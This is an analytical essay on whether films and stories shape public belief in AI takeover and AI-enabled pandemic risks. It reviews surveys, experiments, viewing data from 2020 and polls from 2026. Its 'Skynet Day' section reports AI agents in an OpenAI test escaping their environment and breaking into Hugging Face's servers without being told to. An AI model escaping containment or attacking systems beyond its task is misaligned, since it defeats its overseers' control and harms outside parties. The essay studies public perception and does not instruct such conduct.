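*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable's expansion follows an especially slow and comprehensible path because a faster one would have felt less plausible, even though history sometimes moves in leaps. It calls the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Its example of real events that would seem implausible in fiction is the AI company xAI, which launched a pornographic anime companion and won a defence contract while its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. If this is right, how realistic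 a story feels is a poor guide to what will happen, and it would be a mistake to trust the pandemic warning more because *Contagion* feels real.

Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario of that name both as a forecast and as fiction meant to convert the reader. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer the first reading, and invite critics to say where the forecast goes wrong. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded with a proposal that individuals should have AI on their own machines that is loyal to them. In the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that in the ending where everyone dies, humanity never works out how to make AI loyal. The scenario helped by giving the two men one definite step to disagree about. But Kokotajlo is describing what happens in a story he helped write, and a sceptic would still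 want to know why the real world should go the same way.

As with *Slaughterbots*, no published study seems to have measured how *AI 2027*, the Sable story or either film changed anyone's beliefs. The best anecdote is about JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in a 2025 interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, adding that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", and Vance said he didn't know.

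## What surveys and experiments show

The dispute over films rests on the assumption that people find an AI-enabled pandemic easier to believe in than an AI takeover. A survey can check this by asking the same people how likely each one is. If they rate the pandemic as more likely, researchers would need an experiment to show whether films are the reason, because people could have better reasons, such as having lived through a pandemic. Researchers have done parts of both the survey and the experiment, mostly while studying other questions.

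### Misuse and loss of control in the same survey

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate separately how likely 18 risks were and how much damage each would do. The risks ranged from loss of privacy to terrorist attacks with AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The experts had written papers for leading machine-learning conferences. Only about one in 67 of the experts emailed took part, so those with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented.

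Voters and experts both thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than other risks but much more damaging. Voters rated misuse by terrorists as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, which fits the idea that the public readily believes in a human attacker. Voters also rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, and the gap was wider (0.66, against 0.32 for terrorist misuse, in the units of the statistical model). The two figures come from separate comparisons, so the difference between them may mean little. Still, if robot films had taught the public to laugh at extreme AI risks, voters would probably have rated those risks as less likely than the experts did.

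A terrorist attack and the end of civilisation also differ greatly in how many people they would kill. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least ten people, a 1% chance of one that kills at least a million, and a 1% chance of an AI takeover that kills at least a million. She finds an attack and a takeover equally likely at the same death toll, but a survey that asked her about a "terrorist attack" and the "collapse of civilisation" would record a wide gap between them.

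Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical risks likely, and those who thought geopolitical risks likely tended to think catastrophic risks likely. The experts' answers were less correlated. Some voters probably apply a general level of worry about AI to whatever risks the survey lists, and many may not weigh the warnings against each other.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI would do within ten years. Brauner and colleagues converted the six possible answers to a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely) in steps of 40, so the mildest "likely" answer scores +20 and the mildest "unlikely" answer scores −20.

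| In ten years, AI … | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +91 |
| determines warfare | +24 | +40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

None of the 71 statements mentions a pandemic or a biological weapon. The closest is misuse by criminals, but that also includes fraud. Its 50-point lead over loss of control therefore doesn't show that an engineered pandemic would have the same lead.

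The rest of the table is a better test of how *The Terminator* affects the credibility of the takeover warning. On average, the public thought it slightly unlikely that AI would become conscious or see humans as a threat, but slightly likely that humans would lose control of it. If robot films made the warning less credible, people who reject Skynet's consciousness and hostility should also reject loss of control. Only about one person in 24 rated any particular pair of statements, so these averages come from mostly different people. But each person rated a random selection of statements, and many people evidently can reject the film's version of the danger without rejecting loss of control.

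The gap between criminal misuse and loss of control was wider among experts (115 points) than among the public (50 points). Experts presumably know more about AI and rely less on films to picture it, so if knowledge widens the gap, films can't be its only cause. Part of the reason may be that misuse requires fewer unprecedented events than loss of control does.

All these people answered before the AI incidents of July 2026, which may have changed some minds.

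### Being worried about something and expecting it

Some surveys of experts mention engineered viruses or weapons directly, but they measure concern. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Only false information and the manipulation of public opinion scored higher, and an AI takeover was not among the top five.

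The paper concedes that people might worry about a scenario because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A researcher who gives an engineered pandemic a one-in-a-thousand chance could reasonably call it an extreme concern, since it might kill ten million people. Her neighbour could choose the same answer because he expects one within five years. The survey counts both in the 73%, although only the neighbour thinks a pandemic will happen.

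Questions about concern and severity can also produce quite different rankings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from 24 kinds of risk the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Random choices would have given each kind 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but ranked twentieth when specialists rated the risks by severity.

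Brauner and colleagues found that the public's risk ratings only weakly predicted how likely they thought something was. Across 71 statements, the correlation was 0.15, so the two ratings had only about 2% of their variation in common. Oddly, people also rated AI that supervises their private lives as riskier (+67) than AI that destroys humanity (+42). Perhaps they rated the second lower because they didn't expect it, or couldn't take the statement seriously enough to rate it as written.

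Opposing an AI technology is also different from expecting a machine uprising. Someone who thinks an uprising is nonsense may still want to ban autonomous weapons because they will shoot the wrong people, and someone who expects an uprising may oppose a ban because they think other countries would ignore it. Most research on fiction and AI measures support or opposition, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether films make a takeover seem more or less likely.

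### What people think of first

In a 2023 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, few people named AI when asked an open question about what might cause human extinction. That result is now mostly of historical interest. Open questions also measure what comes to mind rather than what people believe. Someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and an asteroid may still say an AI takeover is quite likely when an interviewer asks about it.

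In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults an open question about what AI brings to mind (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Robots were mentioned by 554 of them. About 11% named something from science fiction, but only 35 people (under 2%) named the Terminator or Skynet. Amazon's Alexa had 45 mentions. Another 56 people said that AI would take over or end the world.

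People who often watched science fiction were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. Those who named one were no less supportive of AI than everyone else. These respondents seem to have named Skynet mostly because they remembered it. The survey gave each person only one text box, though, and many typed a single word.

Longer interviews give different results. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, none studying science or technology. Fifty mentioned science fiction unprompted. When the interviewers asked for a very negative future with AI and robots, many thought of *The Terminator* first. Some, like the student who answered "Like the Matrix!", expected a film's title to explain what they meant.

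The difference probably comes from the question as well as the length of the interview. Someone asked about AI can think of the voice assistant in her kitchen, but someone asked to picture an AI catastrophe is more likely to draw on a film. People who hear a speaker warn of an AI takeover are closer to the second situation, so the rarity of Skynet in the American survey should reassure the speaker only a little.

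### Labels, reminders and pictures

In a 2018 study, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether reminders of such films change opinions. They described the study on the politics site Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Both sides assumed that the films influenced public opinion.

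Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them. They also asked which films and series people had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with murderous machines. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

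Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who explained their opposition in their own words gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who dislike these weapons have real objections to them, and that killer-robot films have no measurable effect on people outside a small group of fans.

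This is the best evidence for the view that fiction has little effect on the general public, but it has limitations. With 500 people in each half and a yes-or-no question, chance alone can easily produce a six-percentage-point difference, so the experiment would often miss a smaller effect. Being asked about a film is also a much weaker influence than watching it. And most Americans already knew about killer robots. If decades of films had made everyone ten points more hostile to such weapons, both halves would have shifted equally, and the experiment would have shown no difference between them.

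Pictures had a clearer effect in a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe. Participants saw text presenting AI either as progress or as a danger that could get out of control. The text came with pictures of either menacing machines from fiction, such as Skynet and the robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films, or friendly robot helpers. Support for AI was highest among those who saw the hopeful text with friendly robots and lowest among those who saw the warning with menacing machines.

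People who saw the menacing pictures with the warning were the least favourable to AI of all. This seems to count against the idea that a Terminator above a headline makes a warning look silly, because people who dismissed the warning should have stayed fairly favourable. But the experiment measured support for AI, not how likely people thought a takeover was. An unpleasant picture might turn readers against the technology without making them think a takeover is any likelier, and they might even think it less likely.

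Describing AI in human terms, as robot films and some writing about AI do, seems to matter less. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026. The participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles. One version of a passage said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. Other participants read about systems that recommend films and products, in articles that also came in two such versions. After the researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, 815 remained.

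Describing the systems in human terms made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on whether people thought humans could lose control of AI. For language models alone, the evidence was too weak to show whether there was an effect.

A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic AI risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the drop in confidence was about 37, meaning the data fitted a real change about 37 times better than no change. A single session can therefore change people's opinions, so stubbornness probably doesn't explain the small effect of human-sounding language.

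It is unclear whether reading the text changed the group's belief that people will lose control of AI. They responded to different statements about losing control before and after reading, and no comparison group read something neutral, so a small change would have been hard to detect. Even an openly alarming text had a much clearer effect on how people felt about AI than on whether they expected to lose control of it.

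In experiments published in 2018, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris had people watch or read fiction. After dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel government, participants became more willing to say that radical or violent political action could be justified. A violent action film without an oppressive government did not have the same effect, which suggests that the plot mattered more than the fighting. Fiction can therefore change an attitude within an hour. However, the attitude that changed was about what is right, and the researchers did not ask participants how likely their own government was to become a dictatorship.

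### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of science-fiction films had no effect across the whole sample. But people who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the difference was larger when the questions about films came first.

The order of the questions was randomized, so being reminded of the films probably made the keen viewers more hostile. But the experiment can't show why keen viewers reacted this way, because their viewing habits were not randomized. Years of watching robots kill people may have made them wary, as cultivation theory would suggest. They may instead have already distrusted machines and enjoyed seeing their suspicions confirmed, or the kind of person who seeks out science fiction may also think harder about new weapons.

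Interviewing the same people twice helps a little, because researchers can see whether viewing comes before a change of opinion. In September and October 2020, Brewer and colleagues again measured support for AI among 1,205 of their respondents, on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, science-fiction viewing in March did not predict a change in support by the autumn.

The average concealed some differences between viewers, as the study's estimates of support in the autumn show.

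| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news were more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology were much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news made the sinister machines seem exaggerated, while people dwelt on them in conversation because they are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had not predicted the second pattern. Together, the interactions in their model, including the one between news and conversation, explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's answers. Neither the claim that robot films frighten people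 nor the claim that they reassure them fits both groups of fans.

How realistic viewers find the films might matter more than how many they watch. Nader and colleagues analysed 1,222 survey responses and reported a link between finding on-screen AI realistic and picturing real AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot. Again, it is unclear which causes which, since a person who already expects killer robots will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic.

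One American survey did measure how likely people thought future technologies were. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 adults about two technologies that exist only in fiction and speculation: copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. People said how much they supported each one and how likely humans were to develop it. They also said how often they watched science fiction and how absorbed they felt while watching.

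People who felt more absorbed, an experience called narrative transportation, tended to rate both technologies as more likely. On a four-step scale from 0 to 3, those who felt very absorbed gave ratings an estimated 0.3 points higher for mind copying and 0.5 points higher for habitable planets than those who felt not at all absorbed. These estimates account for age, education, and how much science fiction and science news people consumed. The difference associated with following science news closely was larger, at nearly 0.9 points for each technology.

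Here too, the results for support and likelihood differed. Absorbed viewers were more likely to expect mind copying but no more likely to support it. More absorbed viewers also found the inventions more believable, which goes against the idea that science fiction makes its subjects seem ridiculous. But this is a correlation from a single survey, and viewers who already expect people to live on Mars may be more easily absorbed in a story about it. Also, neither technology is a threat, and people may be more willing to believe in a future they would enjoy.

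### Imagining a future and expecting it

The availability heuristic and the 1985 experiment with an invented disease both suggest that people expect what they can easily picture. Vicsek and Pinter got a different result when they asked students to imagine good and bad futures, likely or not, and then asked what they expected to happen.

More than half the students found the bad future easier to describe. Their bad futures included wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots to wash the dishes. Yet they mostly expected the dishwashing robots and thought the disasters unlikely, even though they could describe the disasters in far more detail.

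Only six of the students called science fiction completely unrealistic, and two found it highly realistic. The rest thought the films exaggerated something true, and typically put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. This response falls between believing a warning and laughing at it, and a survey like Brauner and colleagues', which asked only about the next ten years, would miss it. A student who expects a takeover in 2150 and one who thinks it impossible could both answer "very unlikely".

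For people who want action now, the most damaging response may be to see the danger as real but generations away. A legislator who sees it that way can agree with a speech about the danger and do nothing, whereas new evidence might surprise one who thinks it is impossible. But a date is easier to revise than a flat refusal to believe, and some of the students interviewed in 2024–25 said that ChatGPT had made the films seem less far-fetched. Others said that using such systems had shown them how much the films exaggerated.

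Vicsek and Pinter think people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. This matches the complaint about *The Terminator*, but they inferred it from their interviews and did not test it. A few of the Budapest students had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a separate study of AI in medicine, quotes a focus-group member who first encountered AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem "a fantasy world". Critics of robot films have people like these in mind, but the two studies provide only a few examples.

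It was also hard to find anyone in the interviews whom the films had not reached. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up unprompted. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." He may be right, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Students in Budapest may also differ from older people or those who never went to university.

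### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would randomly assign adults to watch one of five films, cut to the same length: *Contagion*, a factual documentary about the 1918 influenza, *Terminator 2*, the film of *AI 2027*, or a documentary about rivers. Everyone would then read short, sober accounts of the pandemic and AI warnings, in random order, and estimate the chance that each comes true.

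The two questions would have to match. One could ask how likely it is that, within thirty years, people use AI to cause a pandemic that kills at least 100 million. The other could ask how likely it is that, within thirty years, AI systems take control from humans and kill at least as many. Separate questions would cover how frightening each event is and which laws people would support. The result that matters is how the film changes the gap between the two answers:

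gap = judged chance of the pandemic − judged chance of the takeover

effect of a film = average gap after that film − average gap after the river documentary

Suppose people who watched the river documentary give the pandemic a 20% chance and the takeover a 10% chance, a gap of ten points. After *Terminator 2*, the takeover figure might fall to 6%, widening the gap to 14 points, or rise to 14%, narrowing it to six. The main views predict different results. The researchers would need to report both answers as well as the gap, since the gap could also widen because people found the pandemic more believable.

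| View | After *Contagion* | After *Terminator 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak films lend credibility and robot films take it away | The pandemic seems likelier | The takeover seems less likely |
| Robot films help people grasp the warning | No particular prediction | The takeover seems likelier |
| Fiction has little effect on most people | Almost no change | Almost no change |

If the influenza documentary raises people's estimates of the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic as much as *Contagion* does, then *Contagion* affects those estimates only by reminding people of a real danger. The film of *AI 2027* would show whether a story about AI is more persuasive when it features meetings and memos instead of robots.

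Researchers could also ask separately how likely an attempt is, how likely it is to succeed with AI's help, and how likely the disease is to spread. If *Contagion* raises viewers' estimates for the first two questions as well as the third, they are inferring things that aren't in the film.

Such an experiment would need a lot of people. If answers typically vary by about 30 points around the average, the number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect on the gap is roughly

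2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 5² ≈ 565

Five groups would then need about 2,800 people. Detecting a two-point effect would take more than 17,000. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values used to limit the risk of mistaking chance for an effect and the risk of missing a real effect, respectively.

A second random split could address the dispute about headlines. Half of each group would see a metal skull above the takeover warning, and the other half would see a photograph of a data centre. Some of those who saw the skull could also read a sentence explaining that the danger does not depend on humanoid robots or hatred. If they thought a takeover more likely than those who saw only the skull, that would be a good argument for keeping the comparison and correcting it. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effects last.

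Because people have known about the Terminator for forty years, even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more viewing. To test cultivation, researchers would have to follow children for years, starting before most of them had seen such films, and record what they watched and what they came to expect from AI. They could not randomly assign what children watched for a decade, so they would still have to work out whether the films made some children fear AI or whether children who already feared it chose the films.

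## When events resembled the films: Contagion in 2020 and Skynet in 2026

In early 2020 a new virus spread around the world, as in *Contagion*. In July 2026 AI agents attacked a company without being told to, which reminded people of Skynet from the *Terminator* films. These events offer a rough test of whether films make such events more believable or the events make the films more believable.

If seeing a film makes a similar event more believable, people who had already seen *Contagion* should have taken the first reports from Wuhan more seriously than people who hadn't. Events may also make films more believable, in which case viewers should have found *Contagion* more realistic once the outbreak began. Both effects can occur in the same person, who hears the news, rents the film, and then finds the news more frightening.

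### The rush to watch *Contagion*

At the end of December 2019, *Contagion* ranked 270th among the older films in the Warner Bros. catalogue. By early March 2020 it ranked second, behind only the Harry Potter films, as Sperling reported in *'Contagion,' Steven Soderbergh’s 2011 thriller, is climbing up the charts* (2020).

*Contagion* began its rise in late January 2020. It was thirteenth on the iTunes rental chart on Monday 27 January and tenth the next day, among much newer films such as *Joker* and *Parasite*, according to SlashFilm's *Coronavirus Outbreak Has Put Steven Soderbergh's 'Contagion' In The Top 10*. There were about 6,000 confirmed cases worldwide by then. CinemaBlend's *Contagion Is Getting A Huge Streaming Boost Because Of The Coronavirus* reports that the film slipped to fifteenth on Wednesday.

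TorrentFreak's *Coronavirus Outbreak Triggers Surge in Pirated Downloads of the Film 'Contagion'* puts the usual number of pirate downloads at about 200 a day. The number rose to 1,543 on 24 January, the day after China sealed off Wuhan, and to 9,369 on 25 January. A week later it passed 25,000, about 125 times the usual number. These counts are approximate, but Google searches followed a similar curve, and both rose again at the end of February. Fortune (2020) reported that visits to pirate streaming sites for the film were up 5,609% on the year before, or 57 times as many.

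Statista's *Searches for 'Contagion Movie' Spike on Google* (2020) uses Google's scale, on which 100 marks the peak in searches. "Contagion movie" scored between 4 and 8 for most of 2019, so if searches peaked in early 2020, they rose at least twelvefold. CinemaBlend reported a rise of only 89% since 20 January, perhaps because its writer mistook points on this scale for percentages.

In February 2020, Contagion ranked highest close to the outbreak. Suid-Kaap Forum (2020), a South African newspaper, listed it as seventh in Singapore, eighth in Hong Kong, 20th in the United States, 24th in Australia and 55th in Britain. This may be because Hong Kong features in the plot and people in both Asian cities remembered SARS, rather than because of distance.

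In all these figures, the audience grew after the news broke. *Contagion* had been on sale for years and was no more accurate in late January than in December. Its reputation for realism, rather than the outbreak, probably explains why people chose it over *Outbreak*. The figures can't show that the film made the virus more believable, because these viewers had heard of the virus before they looked for the film.

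### Why people watched

Barry Jenkins, who directed *Moonlight*, told Sperling that he had paid $12.99 to rewatch *Contagion* because he was curious "how well it would line up to what is happening right now". It felt to him like a documentary in which film stars played real people, and it scared him. The news had changed since he first saw the film, but he didn't say how realistic he had found it then.

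Burns, who wrote *Contagion*, heard from strangers who praised its accuracy, others who accused him of belonging to the Illuminati, and one person who asked whether it was safe to fly to Hong Kong. He was alarmed that anyone would ask a screenwriter instead of a doctor. The film includes a false herbal cure, and in early March Soderbergh sent him a news story about rising sales of elderberry, another herbal remedy.

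Testoni, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Catharsis Through Cinema*, interviewed 15 Italians who had watched films or series about contagion during the lockdown of March to May 2020. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. Six participants had watched *Contagion*, while others had chosen less likely stories, such as *I Am Legend* and *Resident Evil*. Participants gave four main reasons for watching: to understand what was happening, to control their fear, to see a character in their own situation, or because they had come across the film by chance and noticed the resemblance.

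Paola had read a lot about the virus but still hoped a film could add something. Leonardo, who spent two months alone, liked the scientific approach of *Contagion* and was reassured to know that real researchers were doing similar work. The film also made him think about what could still go wrong. Daniele became very anxious at the idea that touching a pole on a bus could infect everyone aboard.

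Rosanna and Laura didn't doubt that the virus existed, but both used fiction to make the pandemic feel less real. Rosanna had to go to work every day and was afraid of catching the virus there. In the evenings she watched *The Hot Zone*, a realistic series about Ebola, and imagined that the danger was only "an improbable plot of a film". She watched it repeatedly because she knew who would survive. Laura, who had recently returned from China, watched the Korean film *Flu* ironically with her boyfriend to make the lockdown seem less tragic.

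Francesca hadn't been looking for an outbreak film, and she was surprised that some moments in the opening scenes matched what she was living through. She said it was "obviously the whole context in real life" that made the film seem realistic, which is direct testimony that an event can make a film believable. However, her remark has the same interview number as Paola's in the study. This is a labelling mistake, so it isn't certain that her film was *Contagion*.

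The realism of *Contagion* affected people in opposite ways. Annarita saw the film's mass graves and pictured her father in one. She was also furious that the characters couldn't get masks, because she couldn't either, but the fall in cases at the end gave her a little hope. Alessia found the film reassuring because its virus was deadlier than the real one and its characters shot each other over food. Stolworthy (2020) noted in *Contagion becomes one of most-watched films online in wake of coronavirus pandemic* that the director Edgar Wright also recommended the film for its "glimmer of hope".

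*Surfing uncertainty with screams* (Miller, White and Scrivner, 2024) argues that people enjoy uncertainty when they can reduce it, and that horror films attract them by letting them explore a threat and make it more predictable. This theory fits several of these viewers. Paola wanted to know what might happen, and Rosanna liked knowing it in advance. The theory explains why someone would watch such a film, but doesn't explain whether she would believe it.

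Testoni and colleagues recruited participants through a Facebook notice for people who had felt the need to watch epidemic films, and then through those people's acquaintances. Anyone who found such films silly or couldn't bear them had little reason to respond. The researchers spoke to participants only after they had watched the films, so the study relied on participants' memories of what they had thought before.

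### Whether earlier viewers were better prepared

Testing whether films had made the pandemic easier to believe in required comparing people who had seen such films with people who hadn't. *Pandemic practice* (Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison among 310 Americans in April 2020. Of these, 72 had never seen a pandemic film, 143 had seen one or two, 73 several and 22 many.

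Participants also rated how far they agreed with five statements about being prepared. The two most closely tied to the overall score were that the consequences of the outbreak had taken them by surprise and that they could never have imagined a virus having such consequences. People who rejected both scored as well prepared, so the score partly measures whether a pandemic had seemed possible to them.

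People who had seen several or many pandemic films felt better prepared than people who had seen none, after Scrivner and colleagues allowed for age, sex, income and personality. The published test result (an F value of 4.73 with 3 and 298 degrees of freedom) makes it possible to work out how much of the remaining variation in preparedness goes with film viewing:

(3 × 4.73) ÷ (3 × 4.73 + 298) ≈ 0.045

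That is about 4.5%, a small association if it isn't due to chance. The same viewers were neither less distressed nor more cheerful than other people.

The results for other genres make realism look less important. Fans of zombie, apocalypse and alien-invasion films also felt better prepared, by 0.11 points for each step on a seven-point scale of how much they liked these films. That amounts to about two-thirds of a point between someone who strongly denied being a fan and someone who strongly agreed. Zombies are unrealistic, but these films do show shops running out of food and governments losing control. Fans of horror in general felt no better prepared, though they reported slightly less distress.

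The study recorded how many pandemic films people had seen, but not whether they had seen them before the outbreak. Someone who worried early, stocked up in January and then rented *Contagion* would count as a viewer whom the film had prepared. People were also judging in April how well they had foreseen events in the winter, and people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were. Scrivner himself wrote in Nautilus' *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic* that the study "wasn't designed to test causation".

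A personality trait could also lead people both to watch such films and to prepare. Scrivner and colleagues tested morbid curiosity, an interest in learning about dangerous things. Morbidly curious people had seen more pandemic films but felt no better prepared, so this trait probably doesn't explain the link. A habit of following health news might explain it, but the study did not measure that.

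Enthusiasm for these films was also less common than the charts suggest. Of the 310 participants, 123 said they currently had no interest in pandemic films, and only 32 were very interested.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were working on a task that OpenAI had given them, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

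Later that month the Associated Press called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July, in an article carried by the Washington radio station WTOP. The break-in had happened more than a week before that date, so the name marks the day the news spread. The article doesn't say who invented the name or how many people used it.

The article also compares the agents to the alien queen in *Aliens* who works out how to use a lift, the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. Each does something people had assumed it couldn't, which describes the July attack better than a nuclear war does. The article says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests AI models for dangers, called the attack "the first true AI safety incident", without comparing it to a film.

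People had used the name Skynet for different things before. Israel's military developed a system called Lavender that rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. When this became known, someone wrote on Reddit that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The objection was to what people were using Lavender for, since it hadn't escaped or disobeyed anyone. Because people have used the name for both Lavender and the July attack, readers can gather from it that a machine is frightening, but not what it did.

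The article opens by saying that James Cameron "did warn us", but later says he probably wasn't trying to. The idea for *The Terminator* came to him, according to legend, in a fever dream, whereas the makers of *Contagion* consulted epidemiologists and set out to warn people. Cameron has since warned about AI directly. In 2023 he called its weaponisation the biggest danger, and in 2024 he said the Skynet problem "is an actual thing".

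Two months after the attack, NPR journalists Scott Detrow and Geoff Brumfiel discussed films about killer AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had warned that AI could "utterly dominate us" if it went rogue, and Detrow said this had made him think of *The Matrix*. He also found it hard to believe that Cameron's old films now felt like important warnings. Still, he didn't think AI was anywhere close to taking over nuclear missile silos.

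Brumfiel, who covers science, preferred *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in the building to die. The audience realises at the end that it never knew what the robot was thinking. Brumfiel had the same feeling about the Hugging Face attack, in which some 1,200 agents exchanged messages that struck him as "zany". He took the attack seriously, calling it "sci-fi coming to life", but he rejected the film most people mention, doubting that the world was heading for "'The Terminator' scenario just yet".

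He also drew a comparison with the people who built nuclear weapons, who he said knew the weapons were a bad idea but feared that somebody else would build them first. The comparison explains why companies might keep developing AI despite their own warnings, and people can accept it without believing in a robot uprising.

The columnist Rich Lowry objected to the whole comparison in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), arguing that people who have seen how *The Terminator* turns out are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI control of nuclear weapons. A film might well deter people from making a particular decision, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone deciding to give them access. Lowry doesn't mention the attack, even when he says that an AI without a body could presumably be "unplugged or contained".

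His better argument is that a hostile AI would have to act in the physical world to kill everyone, and he can't see how it would. Breaking into a company's servers is a long way from that. He calls a malicious person using AI to design a killer virus "a different scenario" from an AI that turns on people by itself, and he expects that society will eventually need safeguards for biological laboratories. So he uses *The Terminator* to dismiss the takeover warning but accepts that misuse deserves precautions, as the complaint about robot films would predict. However, he is only one columnist, and he also gives reasons that have nothing to do with films.

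### Opinion after July 2026

By September 2026 many Americans told pollsters that AI could destroy humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the 63% total as "about two-thirds". Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

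These figures can't show whether the July attack changed people's views, because they measure those views only once. The Politico poll also took place while current and former Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI might kill everyone. It would be a mistake to compare the poll with older surveys in which people rated such an outcome as unlikely, because someone who gives the destruction of humanity a 5% chance could reasonably call it both unlikely and a moderate risk.

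YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry was about equally common among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) in 2023. By September 2026 it had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. If liberals' concern rose steadily, it gained about half a point a month, or roughly one point between the attack and the later poll. Most of the rise could also have come after July, and two polls more than three years apart can't show which happened.

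Conservatives' concern did not change, even though *The Terminator* isn't aimed at liberals and everyone could read about the attack. This suggests that the resemblance between the two wasn't enough to persuade people, unless something else held conservatives' concern down. Politics may have done so. The Blaze notes that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning artificial superintelligence, while President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead in AI.

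The polls differ on how much views of AI risk vary with politics. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk, a smaller gap than YouGov's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults, taken between 16 and 18 September, in which views did not closely follow party or age.

CBS News and Quinnipiac University both found that Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Misuse by people was still the more widespread fear two months after AI agents had attacked a company on their own. Neither result is specific to pandemics, and both measure worry rather than how likely people think the harm is.

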